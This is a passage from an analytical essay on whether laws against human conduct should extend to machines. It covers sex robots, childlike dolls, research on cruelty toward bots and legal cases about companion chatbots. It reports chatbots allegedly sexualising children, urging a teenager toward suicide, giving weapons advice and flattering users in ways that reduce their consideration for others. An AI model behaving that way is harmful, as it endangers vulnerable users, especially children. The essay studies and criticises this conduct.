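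But millions of people enjoy killing characters in video games, and few conclude that these players want to murder anyone. The philosopher Morgan Luck argues that virtual murder and virtual child abuse are either both acceptable or both wrong. Patridge answers that sexual violence has served to keep a group of people down, while most murders in games have no such association. A game about lynching would have one and be objectionable for the same reason. This answer is good, but it limits the argument to acts with that sort of history, so it gives no general reason to forbid machines to act out crimes.

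Danaher also cites an experiment by Cushman, Gray and colleagues, in which people found it very hard to smash a fake baby's head on a table or hit someone's knee with a fake hammer, though they knew they could do no damage. He infers that anyone who enjoys acting out rape with a robot either lacks this aversion or has overcome it, and that both are bad for his character. The experiment only weakly supports this conclusion, because surgeons overcome an aversion to cutting people open, and actors overcome an aversion to pretending to stab each other, without becoming worse people. The user's enjoyment is better evidence of bad character than his lack of aversion.

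### Whether a meaning can be changed

Danaher later doubted how much a bad meaning could justify. In *The Symbolic-Consequences Argument in the Sex Robot Debate*, Danaher (2017) finds that most objections to sex robots rest on the claim that the robots represent bad sexual norms and will therefore have bad consequences. Sinziana Gutiu, for instance, objects that a robot that always consents teaches men to ignore consent. Kathleen Richardson objects that sex robots copy the relationship between a client and a prostitute, in which only the client's wishes count.

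Danaher agrees that many sex robots would have a bad meaning, but he argues that designers could remove it and societies could reform it. He retells a story from Herodotus about Greeks who burned their dead to honour them and were horrified by the Callatians, who honoured theirs by eating them. The Fore people of Papua New Guinea also ate their dead out of respect, but they caught prion infections from the brains, which gave them a strong moral reason to find another way of showing respect.

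He concludes that the answer has to depend on the consequences. If sex robots turn out to do good, people may have reason to change what the robots mean to them. Because nobody can know the consequences in advance, he suggests treating the technology as a social experiment, with ethical standards like those for medical research.

This argument goes too far. The Fore case shows that a terrible consequence can outweigh a meaning, but it does not show that a meaning is irrelevant unless someone proves a consequence. A racial slur is an insult today even if it may be harmless in three hundred years. The argument is much stronger against punishment than against disapproval, because prison certainly harms the prisoner. A state should have a stronger reason for causing that harm than a meaning that may not last.

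The meaning is hard to remove. Danaher suggests a robot that sometimes refuses at random and otherwise clearly agrees. But users can ignore a refusal, and Sparrow expects that some will. A robot that always agrees represents a woman who never says no. Having the robot shut down after refusing would not help much either, because sex with it could then represent sex with an unconscious woman. Danaher's chapter opens with a scene from the television drama *Humans* in which a teenager at a party switches off a robot waitress so that he can have sex with her, and a girl stops him by asking whether he would do that to a real woman who had been knocked out.

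Sparrow thinks there may be no ethical way to build a realistic female sex robot, and suggests making the robots look like machines. A legislator could turn that suggestion into a design rule, which would intrude on users far less than a criminal offence. In *Building better sex robots*, Danaher has since looked to feminist pornography for an alternative to banning bad sex robots.

### Abuse images and dolls made without a child

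Under American constitutional law, bans that depend on what something expresses are hard to defend. In 1968 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a man who had burned his draft card in protest, because the government needed the cards to run the draft, regardless of what burning one expressed. In 1989 it overturned a conviction for burning the national flag, because the state objected to the message. A legislator who justifies a ban by what the act expresses is usually in the same position as the state in the flag case.

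In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court considered a 1996 federal law that extended the ban on child pornography to any image that "appears to be" of a minor, including computer-made images of children who did not exist. The Court had allowed bans on child pornography because making it abuses real children, and it held that this reason did not cover images made without a child. As *Legal resistance to sex robots* recounts, the Court called the causal link between such images and actual abuse "contingent and indirect". The Court left in place a separate part of the law on altered pictures of real, identifiable children. Using AI to put a real child's face on an invented body has a victim, so a law based on harm can cover it.

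Congress responded in 2003 with the PROTECT Act, which covers obscene images of this kind. The First Amendment does not protect obscenity, and the test for obscenity includes whether the material is patently offensive, so here American law does let a state act largely on grounds of decency. *Legal resistance to sex robots* predicts that the 2003 law would fail for the same reasons as the 1996 one. That seems doubtful where the 2003 law is limited to obscene material, because the 1996 law had no such limit.

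In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a state may not punish people for possessing obscene material in their own homes. A federal judge in Wisconsin applied that ruling to AI-generated images in *United States v. Anderegg* in February 2025. Prosecutors had accused a man of using an image generator to make obscene pictures of children. The judge dismissed the possession charge but allowed the production and distribution charges to proceed, and the government appealed. Possessing sexual pictures of real children has no such protection, because each picture records a crime against a child and a market for them encourages more.

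Childlike sex dolls are harder to classify than pictures. In 2018 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the CREEPER Act, a bill to ban them, but it died in the Senate. Critics said that the bill's findings about abuse lacked evidence, and that a doll does not necessarily depict sexual conduct, as obscene material must. Tennessee has banned possession as well as distribution since July 2019. According to *Legal resistance to sex robots*, a ban on possession is almost certainly unconstitutional under *Stanley*. A court might disagree, because *Stanley* protected a man's choice of what to read and watch, and a doll is arguably equipment. But a state that defends its ban by calling the doll equipment can hardly also argue that the doll is wrong because of its message.

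British prosecutors do not have to deal with the First Amendment. BioEdge's *How is the law going to deal with child sex robots?* explains that they have used an 1876 customs law against importing obscene items to convict people who ordered childlike dolls from abroad. When one defendant argued that his doll was not obscene, the judge replied that any right-thinking person would find it so. Few people would disagree about that doll, but the test would be dangerous where right-thinking people were divided.

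A customs law also applies only to people who import a doll. In *Child sex dolls and robots*, Chatterjee proposes separate offences under Britain's Sexual Offences Act 2003 and justifies them on grounds of harm. The proposal exempts home-made dolls intended only for private use. That exemption makes sense if the aim is to stop a trade, but little sense if the aim is to forbid an insult to children, since a home-made doll is as insulting as an imported one.

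### Telling disgust from principle

Many laws about sex that once seemed to express a community's deepest values now look like prejudice. Sixteen American states still treated interracial marriage as a crime in 1967, and states could punish gay sex until 2003. *Legal resistance to sex robots* describes a pattern in which legislatures ban an unfamiliar practice in the name of public morality, and later courts strike the ban down or police stop enforcing it.

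Supporters of bans on interracial marriage could have said that tolerating such marriages showed contempt for marriage, and many of their neighbours would have agreed. A theory that takes an act's meaning from the majority's reaction would therefore have supported the bans. Anderson and Pildes have a better answer because their theory also applies to what a ban expresses, so the symbolic argument can count against a prohibition as well as for it. A law against interracial marriage expressed contempt for black people, whatever its supporters thought they were protecting.

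A legislator can separate disgust from principle by asking whom the act insults and what in the treatment of those people makes it an insult. Patridge and Sparrow can answer both questions about a robot built for acting out rape: it insults women, because societies have so often excused rape. Someone whose only objection to a doll business is disgust has no answer to either question.

Even a good account of what an act expresses, and why that is wrong, may justify only a mild response. It may be enough reason for a government to refuse to buy a machine, since a government's own purchases express its attitude more clearly than its failure to ban other people's purchases. But it is a poor reason to imprison someone for doing something at home that injures nobody. To justify imprisonment, a legislator needs evidence that the act makes the person more likely to wrong others.

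## Asking whether the machine's act changes how people treat each other

Immanuel Kant thought that a man who has his dog shot because it can no longer earn him a living does the dog no wrong, but still should not do it. In a lecture passage reprinted in *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), he says that a dog's long and faithful service is "an analogue of merit". He thought that looking after the old dog gives its owner practice in the gratitude he owes to people, while shooting it hardens him. *A Critique of the Kantian Theory of Indirect Duties to Animals* (2014) quotes Kant's conclusion that our duties towards animals are "merely indirect duties towards humanity".

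The argument has four steps:

1. People have duties to each other, and they need feelings such as sympathy and gratitude to carry them out well.
2. Animals behave enough like people to arouse the same feelings.
3. Someone who keeps suppressing those feelings towards animals will have less of them for people.
4. Everyone therefore has a duty not to be cruel to animals, and owes it to other human beings.

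The third step is a psychological claim, and Kant had little evidence for it beyond some engravings by Hogarth and a belief that the English kept butchers off juries. *Reconsidering the Status of Animals in Kant's Ethics* (2004) objects that this claim may be false. It also objects to the second step, because Kant thought the analogy between animals and humans was mistaken, so he could more consistently have advised people to stop making it.

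Kant's lectures survive only in notes that other people took. According to *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant* (2004), the only text on the treatment of animals that Kant authorised is a section of *The Doctrine of Virtue*. There he says that a person owes the duty not to be cruel to animals to himself, because cruelty gradually weakens a disposition that helps him treat others well. On this version, cruelty damages a person's character even if nobody else suffers for it.

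### From dogs to robots

*Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots* (Darling, 2012) asked whether people's habit of projecting emotions onto robots could justify limited legal protection for robotic companions, similar to animal abuse laws. According to *Kate Darling on robot ethics* (2013), a set of notes on one of her talks, Darling quoted Kant and pointed out that some American states investigate possible child abuse when someone reports animal abuse in the same household.

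A correlation is enough to justify that practice, but a ban requires that one kind of violence cause the other. If a violent father hits the dog and the child for the same reason, the dog's injuries are a useful warning, but protecting the dog would not protect the child.

Flattery's *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* describes ethicists who believe that people have a strong moral reason to treat some robots as if they had moral status, even if no robot could ever feel anything. The Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for developing AI, says that new technologies should not encourage cruelty to robots that look and act like humans or animals.

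Darling's proposal concerns what people do to robots, but a legislator considering whether to extend a prohibition to machines is usually concerned with what the machine does, such as when a chatbot joins in its user's racial abuse. In that case the user is a companion or an audience, and may be polite to the chatbot. Evidence that kicking a robot makes people violent would not show that listening to a racist chatbot makes them racist, and evidence of the second effect would not show the first.

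### Behaviour and character

Indirect-duty arguments often fail to distinguish the claim that using or watching the machine makes people treat each other worse from the claim that enjoying the act shows bad character, whatever happens afterwards. Experiments can test only the first claim. Sparrow and Danaher relied partly on the second when they discussed robots built for acting out rape.

Many people do judge character in this way. Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, showed 201 people videos of someone mistreating a spider-like, two-legged or humanoid robot. Participants with less progressive moral views tended to judge the abuser's character, while those with more progressive views thought more about future consequences. These findings do not show that the claim about character is true.

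Even if it is true, the law rarely punishes bad character by itself. A man who gloats over his neighbour's bankruptcy shows bad character but commits no offence. A legislator who wants to restrict what people do with machines therefore needs the factual claim that it changes how people treat each other, or must return to the symbolic arguments.

### Whether cruelty and rudeness carry over

Researchers have studied violent video games for longer than any other case of people practising cruelty on something that cannot be hurt. Meta-analyses of this research have produced conflicting results. Craig Anderson and colleagues concluded in 2010 that violent games increase aggression, while Christopher Ferguson concluded in 2015 that the games have minimal effects on children. The researchers disagree partly about which studies are sound and partly about what counts as aggression. Many experiments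 count giving an opponent a loud blast of noise, an act far less serious than assault.

The US Supreme Court considered this research in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), when it struck down California's ban on selling violent games to minors. The majority said most of the studies showed only correlation, and that the effects they found were small and no different from those of other media. A legislator who wants to ban a machine's speech because of its effect on users should expect an American court to ask for better evidence than California had.

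Chatbots and voice assistants reply, which might make them better practice for dealing with people. Guingrich and Graziano (2024), in *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence*, distinguish two possible effects, relief and practice. Someone who shouts at a chatbot might release anger and shout less at other people (relief), or might get used to shouting and shout at them more (practice). They think practice is more likely, partly because earlier research found that venting anger tends not to reduce aggression and can increase it.

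They also cite a study that followed 18 families with a voice assistant for an average of 58 weeks. The researchers found that children often used the aggressive tone of their commands to the assistant when talking with friends and family. One parent said that a son who felt ignored would start shouting, because Google responded to that tone and he thought his parent would too. This is a believable account of how a habit might form. But small children also shout at their parents for other reasons, and the study cannot show how much these children would have shouted without an assistant.

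An experiment can deal with that problem by randomly assigning people to be rude. In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) asked American supervisors to work with ChatGPT on a toy company's response to a safety scandal. They told some participants to praise the chatbot, some to blame it, some to express anger and some to stay neutral. Each participant then wrote an email to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to run a test. Raters who did not know which group each writer was in scored 151 of these emails for negative emotion on a scale from 1 to 5. The emails averaged 2.21 in the blame group and 1.38 in the praise group.

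This is good evidence that the tone people take with a chatbot can affect the next email they write, but weaker evidence that rudeness makes people ruder. Bernays and colleagues report no difference between the blame group and the neutral group, so praising the chatbot may have made people kinder while blaming it did little. They also don't report an effect for the group that expressed anger, which is odd if hostility carries over. And they told people how to behave, so someone who insults a chatbot on instruction may not form the same habit as someone who does it for fun.

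*Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* (Harrell and Traeger, 2025) reports two much larger experiments, with 4,171 participants in all. Each participant played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other, but both do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. The partner was always a program, but the researchers told some participants it was a bot and others it was a person. The participants then played the same game with a real person.

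People who thought they had played with a bot cooperated less with the new human partner. Their odds of cooperating were 0.48 times the other participants' odds in the first experiment and 0.74 times in the second. The second figure is more reliable, because in the first experiment people who had just met a bot were more likely to suspect that the next partner was also a bot. A ratio of 0.74 would lower a 50 per cent chance of cooperating to about 43 per cent.

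The reduction in generosity did not depend on how the bot behaved. Even people who had played with a cooperative bot were less generous afterwards than people who had played with a supposed human making the same moves. Harrell and Traeger trace part of the effect to participants feeling less empathy for a bot from the start. This result therefore gives no special reason to forbid cruelty to bots. If it holds outside the laboratory, it is a reason to be cautious about putting bots where people used to deal with each other, even if everyone behaves politely.

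### When the machine sets the example

The same experiments also tested the effect of the first partner's conduct. A program that copied the participant's previous move encouraged cooperation, and in the second experiment it nearly doubled the odds of cooperating with the next person, compared with a program that moved at random. That benefit had faded by about the fifth round. A program that always betrayed the participant discouraged cooperation, an effect that took a few rounds to appear and then lasted to the end of the game. These findings are more relevant to legislators because they concern the machine's behaviour and not just the user's, but they come from a game played in a single sitting.

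Chatbots can also influence people by what they say. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed a personal issue with an AI model for eight rounds. Those who talked to a flattering model were less inclined to act considerately towards others than those who talked to a model instructed to treat the user's actions as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, but to say so politely. Some of the difference may come from the criticism making people more willing to apologise. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report an effect that outlasts the conversation.

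If chatbots that flatter their users do change how people treat each other, that may call for regulation, but it doesn't support extending a human prohibition to machines, because no law forbids a friend from taking your side in every quarrel. A legislator would have to write a new rule for machines and justify it by the number of people one chatbot talks to, or by how much more readily it flatters them than a friend would.

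A related worry is that people will withdraw from each other. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games. After 21 days, they found no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. Participants who saw the chatbot as more humanlike said it had affected their relationships more, but this perception was not randomly assigned, so it may not have caused the difference.

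Heavier use may have different effects. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, voice chatbots at first seemed better than text ones at reducing loneliness and dependence, but the advantage shrank with heavy use. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) finds that sustained use of AI companions predicts lower well-being, through less contact with other people. This could be a serious harm to the user, but it is not an indirect-duty reason, because a lonely person has not wronged anyone.

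### Sex dolls and substitution

A machine might also make people behave better by giving them an outlet. A doll business in Houston might just as easily have drawn men away from buying sex from women as led men to do so, as campaigners said it would. Suppose a product leads three users to commit an assault they would not otherwise have committed, and stops five others from committing one. A ban would result in two more assaults overall, even though its supporters could truthfully cite three people who were assaulted because of the product.

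Harper, Lievesley and Wanless compared 158 owners of sex dolls with 135 people who owned none in *Exploring the psychological characteristics and risk-related cognitions of individuals*. They report in their abstract that owners scored lower on a questionnaire measure of proclivity for sexual aggression. Before adjustment, the averages were almost the same, at 1.74 for owners and 1.82 for non-owners, and the difference of 0.08 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. Owners scored clearly lower only after the researchers adjusted for 19 other characteristics, including several attitudes that owning a doll might itself affect.

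The owners also scored about a third of a standard deviation higher on seeing women as sex objects and on feeling entitled to sex. Dolan (2022), in *Researchers “astonished” by the number of individuals who consider sex dolls*, describes another study, in which owners who attributed more human qualities to their dolls tended to be more hostile towards women. Either side can find support in these findings, but a survey taken at one time cannot show whether the dolls changed these men or men with such attitudes were more likely to buy dolls.

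The evidence on childlike dolls is thinner. *Exploring the Ownership of Child-Like Sex Dolls* (Harper and Lievesley, 2022) surveyed 85 owners and 120 men attracted to children who owned no doll. The owners reported less interest in abusing a child, by 0.61 standard deviations, but only 38 owners and 41 non-owners answered those questions. Both groups reported similar rates of past offending, but the survey asked about any offence since age 18, so some may have happened before the man owned a doll. The participants came from online forums and had reason to present doll owners as harmless while legislatures were considering bans.

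A research brief from Nottingham Trent University, where both researchers work, says the survey found no evidence that owning such a doll increases the risk of offending. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Exploring the implications of child sex dolls* says there is no evidence that the dolls help to prevent abuse. Both statements can be true, because hardly anyone has studied the question. They lead to opposite policies only because one side expects the state to prove danger and the other expects the owner to prove safety. For an adult doll, the state should have to prove danger. For a childlike one, a legislator might reasonably put the burden on the seller, because the possible harm is so grave and most people would lose nothing under a ban. The legislator should not present that decision about risk as a finding about the dolls' effects.

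Harper and colleagues also cite reviews showing that sexual violence fell in many Western countries as people watched more pornography. This makes it hard to believe that pornography causes a lot of sexual violence. But it does not show that pornography prevents any, because policing, drinking habits and much else changed over the same years.

### Fiction, play and the possibility of kind cruelty

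The argument that practising cruelty on things that cannot feel makes people cruel condemns only acts that in fact harden people. Without that limit, it would seem to condemn actors who play murderers and children who pull the heads off dolls. A legislator therefore can't infer harm from how nasty an act looks.

Kant's critics have long asked whether he would have had to allow cruelty to animals if it taught people to be kind. Similarly, if beating a robot every evening made a man gentler with his family, the indirect argument would favour giving him one, which its defenders may not like. Guingrich and Graziano think such an effect very unlikely, and advise against encouraging anyone to try it, especially children. Someone who would object to the beating even if it worked must have another reason, probably a symbolic one or one about the man's character.

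### If the machine could be wronged

Most people think torturing a dog is wrong because it hurts the dog. Kant's account leaves this out, and critics since Schopenhauer have faulted him for it. If an AI system could suffer, a law that protected it only to keep its users from mistreating other people would make the same mistake. Such a law would also give no reason to stop a person whose cruelty to machines never affected anyone else.

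Camenzind (2021), in *Kantian Ethics and the Animal Turn*, writes that modern Kantians defend the indirect view by pointing out how much it protects animals in practice, but argues that they underestimate how far they still differ from supporters of animal rights. The defence works better for a legislator than for a philosopher. A legislature can forbid an act because it makes people callous, without taking a position on whether the machine feels, and can add a second reason later if it learns that the machine does. The danger is that, with one sufficient reason already in hand, people may become less interested in finding out whether the machine feels.

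### Whether robots are like animals

In *Why robots should not be treated like animals*, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018) reject the comparison between robots and animals on which Darling's argument depends. They think it misleads people about the moral status of humanoid robots, legal liability, and how people's treatment of robots affects their treatment of each other. According to a University of Bergen summary, animals suffer and robots do not. A man who beats a dog has to ignore real pain, but a man who beats a robot may know that it feels none, and so may not be suppressing any sympathy.

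People seem to make this distinction. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* describes a version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment in which participants gave a robot what they believed were electric shocks. All of them went to the maximum of 450 volts. In the best-known version of Milgram's original, where an actor played the victim, about a third refused to go that far.

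The best reply is that the effect depends on what the user perceives rather than on what the machine is. Guingrich and Graziano argue that people who see a mind in a machine use the same mental habits with it as they use with other people, often without noticing. If so, the indirect argument applies much more strongly to a convincing companion than to a crude toy, and it will apply to more machines as they become more lifelike. But the evidence that perceiving a mind causes the effect is still mostly correlational.

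A law that requires people to treat machines as if they had feelings is also odd. Sparrow's *The march of the robot dogs* argues that sentimentality about robot pets breaches a weak duty that people owe themselves, to see the world accurately. A child who learns that it is wrong to hurt a robot's feelings learns to be gentle, but also learns, falsely, that robots have feelings. Sparrow's suggestion of making sex robots look like machines would also reduce this problem, because less lifelike robots arouse less sympathy.

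### What a legislator has to show

A legislator who relies on this justification needs evidence about how users treat other people, and hostile questionnaire answers or selfish moves in a game are only weak evidence of that. The evidence must also show that the machine caused the change, which surveys of people who chose to buy the machine cannot do. Finally, it must concern the act that the law would forbid. The bot experiments would be a poor basis for a law against insulting chatbots, because cooperation also dropped after polite interactions.

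The legislator then has to compare the people the machine makes worse with those it diverts from doing harm. Houston's council had no such comparison in 2018, but it could have allowed the doll business for a limited period and collected the evidence.

The more a law restricts people, the stronger the evidence for it must be. Guingrich and Graziano think that punishing people for abusing a chatbot is politically hopeless, and would rather regulate how the chatbot responds. In 2010 Apple's assistant Siri answered a sexual insult with "I'd blush if I could", and Apple later changed the reply to "I will not respond to that". Fairly modest evidence could justify requiring such a change, because it restricts users very little, but imprisoning users would require far stronger evidence than anyone has found.

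Guingrich and Graziano also suggest an FDA-style agency that would test social AI systems on sample groups before their release. Their Replika trial shows that researchers can randomly assign people to a chatbot and follow them for weeks. Researchers running a trial to support a prohibition would also have to observe how participants treated other people, because those who have become harsher may not notice the change in themselves.

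## Worked example: chatbots that sexualise children or encourage suicide

In many countries it is a crime for an adult to have a sexual conversation with a child or to urge someone to commit suicide. Parents have alleged that companion chatbots did both, sometimes with the same child. Hardly anyone defends chatbots doing this, but people disagree about what exactly the law should forbid and who should be held responsible.

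### What the human offences require

In England, an adult commits the offence of sexual communication with a child by intentionally sending sexual messages to a child under 16 for sexual gratification, unless he reasonably believes the child is 16 or over. A chatbot can send the same messages, but it is not a person aged 18 or over, it presumably gets no gratification, and it may have no beliefs about anyone's age. The main American federal offence requires the offender to knowingly persuade, induce, entice or coerce someone under 18 into unlawful sexual activity, and a chatbot that talks about sex may never try to do that.

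Laws against encouraging or assisting suicide usually require intent too. In England it is a crime to do something capable of encouraging suicide with the intention of encouraging it, even if nobody dies. Florida treats deliberately assisting a suicide as manslaughter. Massachusetts has no such statute, but in 2017 a judge there convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for telling her boyfriend by phone to go through with his suicide. Involuntary manslaughter requires only recklessness, which a prosecutor could prove against a careless company more easily than intent.

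A company can commit many crimes, but it could hardly commit one that requires sexual gratification. A prosecutor normally has to show that the same offender did the act and had the required state of mind. That is hard to show with a chatbot because the software produces the words, the company may know in general that children use the service, and perhaps no human ever learns of a particular child's conversation.

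### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a boy in Florida, started using Character.AI soon after he turned 14 in April 2023. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that he had sexualised conversations with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the chatbot allegedly encouraged him to take his own life. According to Tech Justice Law, an organisation representing his parents, he killed himself immediately after a character told him to "come home" to her.

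His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google in October 2024. This was a civil case, so she did not have to prove that anyone intended her son's death. She argued that the app was a defective product and that the companies had been negligent and had failed to warn its users. She also claimed negligence per se, which treats breaking a protective statute as negligence in itself. Such a claim lets a civil court use a criminal prohibition without convicting anyone, although the claimant still has to show that someone broke it.

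Garcia's product claims relied on strict liability, under which a court can hold a company liable without proof of carelessness. JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who objects that strict liability could discourage AI systems that do far more good than harm. That objection is weaker where the fault is easy to avoid. A company can stop a chatbot from flirting with a 14-year-old while giving up little of value.

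The companies asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds, but in May 2025 she declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The app's maker had compared it to other protected media, but Courthouse News quotes Conway as saying the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are speech". *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech group FIRE, calls this analysis cursory and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades. The group has a point, since no court asks how a novelist strung the words together, but a chatbot, unlike a novelist, replies to troubled readers individually.

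Conway also held that the app was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in it "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. This distinction helps with a missing age check, which is clearly a feature of the app, but much less with a message telling a boy to come home.

No court decided whether the chatbot's words caused the death. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI agreed "in principle" to settle this and several similar suits (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). The court dismissed Garcia's case, giving the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or show good cause to reopen the case. Character.AI had already barred users under 18 from open-ended chat by the time it agreed to settle.

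### How officials have answered

On 25 August 2025 the attorneys general of 44 states and territories wrote to AI companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In the letter, published by the National Association of Attorneys General (2025), they said that conduct which would be unlawful for a human is "not excusable simply because it is done by a machine". They rejected an excuse but did not say who had committed the crime. AI assistants appeared to them to be doing things their criminal laws prohibit, but they threatened executives who "knowingly harm kids".

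Meta's conduct gave them a good example. According to the letter, Meta had approved, in internal documents, assistants that "flirt and engage in romantic roleplay with children" as young as eight. If so, people at Meta had considered the conduct and allowed it, which is much easier to condemn than an unexpected reply from a chatbot.

Florida has gone furthest towards treating a chatbot company as a criminal, though in a case about murder. Prosecutors accuse Phoenix Ikner of killing two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and he had used ChatGPT beforehand. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (Florida Attorney General's office, 2026) explains that Florida law can treat anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as a principal offender. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said. Prosecutors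 subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on users' threats, its rules for reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and staff.

Uthmeier's comparison leaves out the mental-state element. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) reports that Ikner asked when the campus was busiest and how Florida punishes school shooters. A librarian who answered those questions would not be a murderer unless she meant to help with a murder. The state's case may be stronger, because Law360's *Fla. Probes OpenAI Over Alleged ChatGPT FSU Shooting Role* (2026) reports an allegation that ChatGPT also gave tactical advice on weapons. Prosecutors would still have to prove intent within the company.

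The investigation was still under way in September 2026, when Uthmeier said his office was examining how much executives knew. He also called for a new law. CBS News' *Florida proposes fines, monitorship, and state suspension for AI companies* reports that under his proposal, a company could be liable when its AI takes part in a crime, even if the company only distributes the product. Uthmeier is separately suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under consumer protection law. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that in late September he asked the court for a temporary injunction that would, among other things, keep minors off ChatGPT.

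California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, imposes civil duties on operators of companion chatbots instead of creating a crime. Operators must have a procedure to prevent their chatbots from producing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user every three hours that they are talking to a machine, and take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the user to engage in sexual conduct. Someone injured by a violation can sue the operator for at least $1,000 per violation. The law's weakness is that the duties toward minors apply only if the operator knows the user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to ask users their age.

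The GUARD Act, a federal bill, would create two crimes. The version before the U.S. Congress since May 2026 would make it an offence to make a chatbot publicly available while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct, or that it "solicits, induces, or coerces" them to commit suicide or violence. Each offence would carry a fine of up to $250,000. This largely avoids the problem of scattered elements, because the forbidden act is releasing the chatbot and the relevant knowledge is the company's own. The bill would also ban minors from using AI companions, require operators to verify every companion user's age, and forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals, the conduct at issue in Pennsylvania's case. A committee approved the bill unanimously in April (Senator Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots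 Passes Committee*, 2026).

Tennessee legislators proposed harsher laws. One bill would have made it a Class A felony, the state's most serious class, to knowingly train an AI system to provide emotional support or act as a companion, according to PPC Land's *Tennessee senator introduces bill that could make AI companion training a felony*. According to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493* (2026), the version that became law in May 2026 only orders a study. Another bill created an offence of "coercive suicide". As introduced, it applied to anyone who owns an AI system that advises or encourages someone to commit suicide, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1815* (2026). State of Tennessee's *Tracked and Passed Legislation* lists the new offence without mentioning AI, so the rule about owners may not have survived. That rule would have been strange, because an owner could have committed the crime without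 knowing the conversation had taken place.

### What each justification supports

Part of the harm of sexual solicitation depends on a human doing it. Police pursue adults who solicit children online largely to stop them before they meet and abuse a child, and a chatbot cannot meet a child in person. But sexual conversation can itself harm a child. It exploits the child's trust and may teach the child that sexual attention from an adult is normal, which would make the child easier for a human abuser to approach. This harm is harder to measure than a death, but the public would lose almost nothing from a ban on such conversations, so modest evidence is enough to justify one.

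The harm of suicide does not depend on who encouraged it. A chatbot may be more dangerous than a person, because a frightened friend might call a suicidal boy's parents, while a chatbot may carry on the conversation. It is therefore easy to justify a ban on encouraging suicide, but harder to justify a ban on discussing it. JURIST cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million users, or about 1.2 million people, discuss suicide with it each week. Some of them may have nobody else to talk to.

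It is also hard to say which words encourage suicide. "Come home" might be an invitation to die or a line from a love story. A list of forbidden sentences would miss it, but a duty of care would require the operator to act reasonably when a child who has talked about suicide is role-playing a romance with its chatbot. Many lawyers might support such a duty. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants overwhelmingly agreed that chatbots meet the traditional conditions for imposing fiduciary duties.

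The case for an age limit is less clear. Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* objects that the bill makes no exception for older teenagers or for products that parents have approved. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, prefers parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Under Feinberg's version of the harm principle, a legislator should choose these measures if they would work as well as an age limit. They may not, because safeguards for children don't protect a child whom the operator believes to be an adult. This problem supports checking users' ages more than it supports barring 17-year-olds from every companion app.

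The symbolic justification supports a narrower ban. The attorneys general said they were "uniformly revolted" by Meta's policy, which expresses only disgust, but they also gave a reason when they accused the company of disregarding children's well-being. A company that approves flirting with eight-year-olds shows contempt for them, whether or not a particular child suffers, because it treats them as a means of keeping people on its app. The same reasoning applies to a company that knows its chatbot urges users to die and leaves it running, but not to one that tried hard to prevent such a reply and failed.

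The indirect-duty justification adds little when the user is a child, because the child is the victim. A boy might learn from a chatbot to press his classmates for sex, much as children in the voice assistant study seemed to carry over the commanding tone they used with the assistants. That possibility could support a duty to design the chatbot carefully, but it would hardly justify creating a crime.

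In the table, a full ban forbids the conduct itself and does not take the chatbot off the market.

| Conduct | Harm | What the act expresses | Effect on how people treat each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual conversation with a child | Full ban, with age checks and possibly an age limit | Full ban on knowingly offering it | Duty of care at most |
| Encouraging a child's suicide | Full ban on encouragement, and a duty of care | Full ban on knowingly allowing it | Nothing |
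| Encouraging an adult's suicide | Duty of care | Full ban on knowingly allowing it | Nothing |
| Sexual role play between an adult and a child character | Nothing | Ban on offering it, though not prison for the user | Nothing without better evidence |

All three justifications therefore support making companies prevent their chatbots from having sexual conversations with children. The first two also support a rule against chatbots encouraging suicide, but the third gives no further reason for one.

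### When the user is an adult

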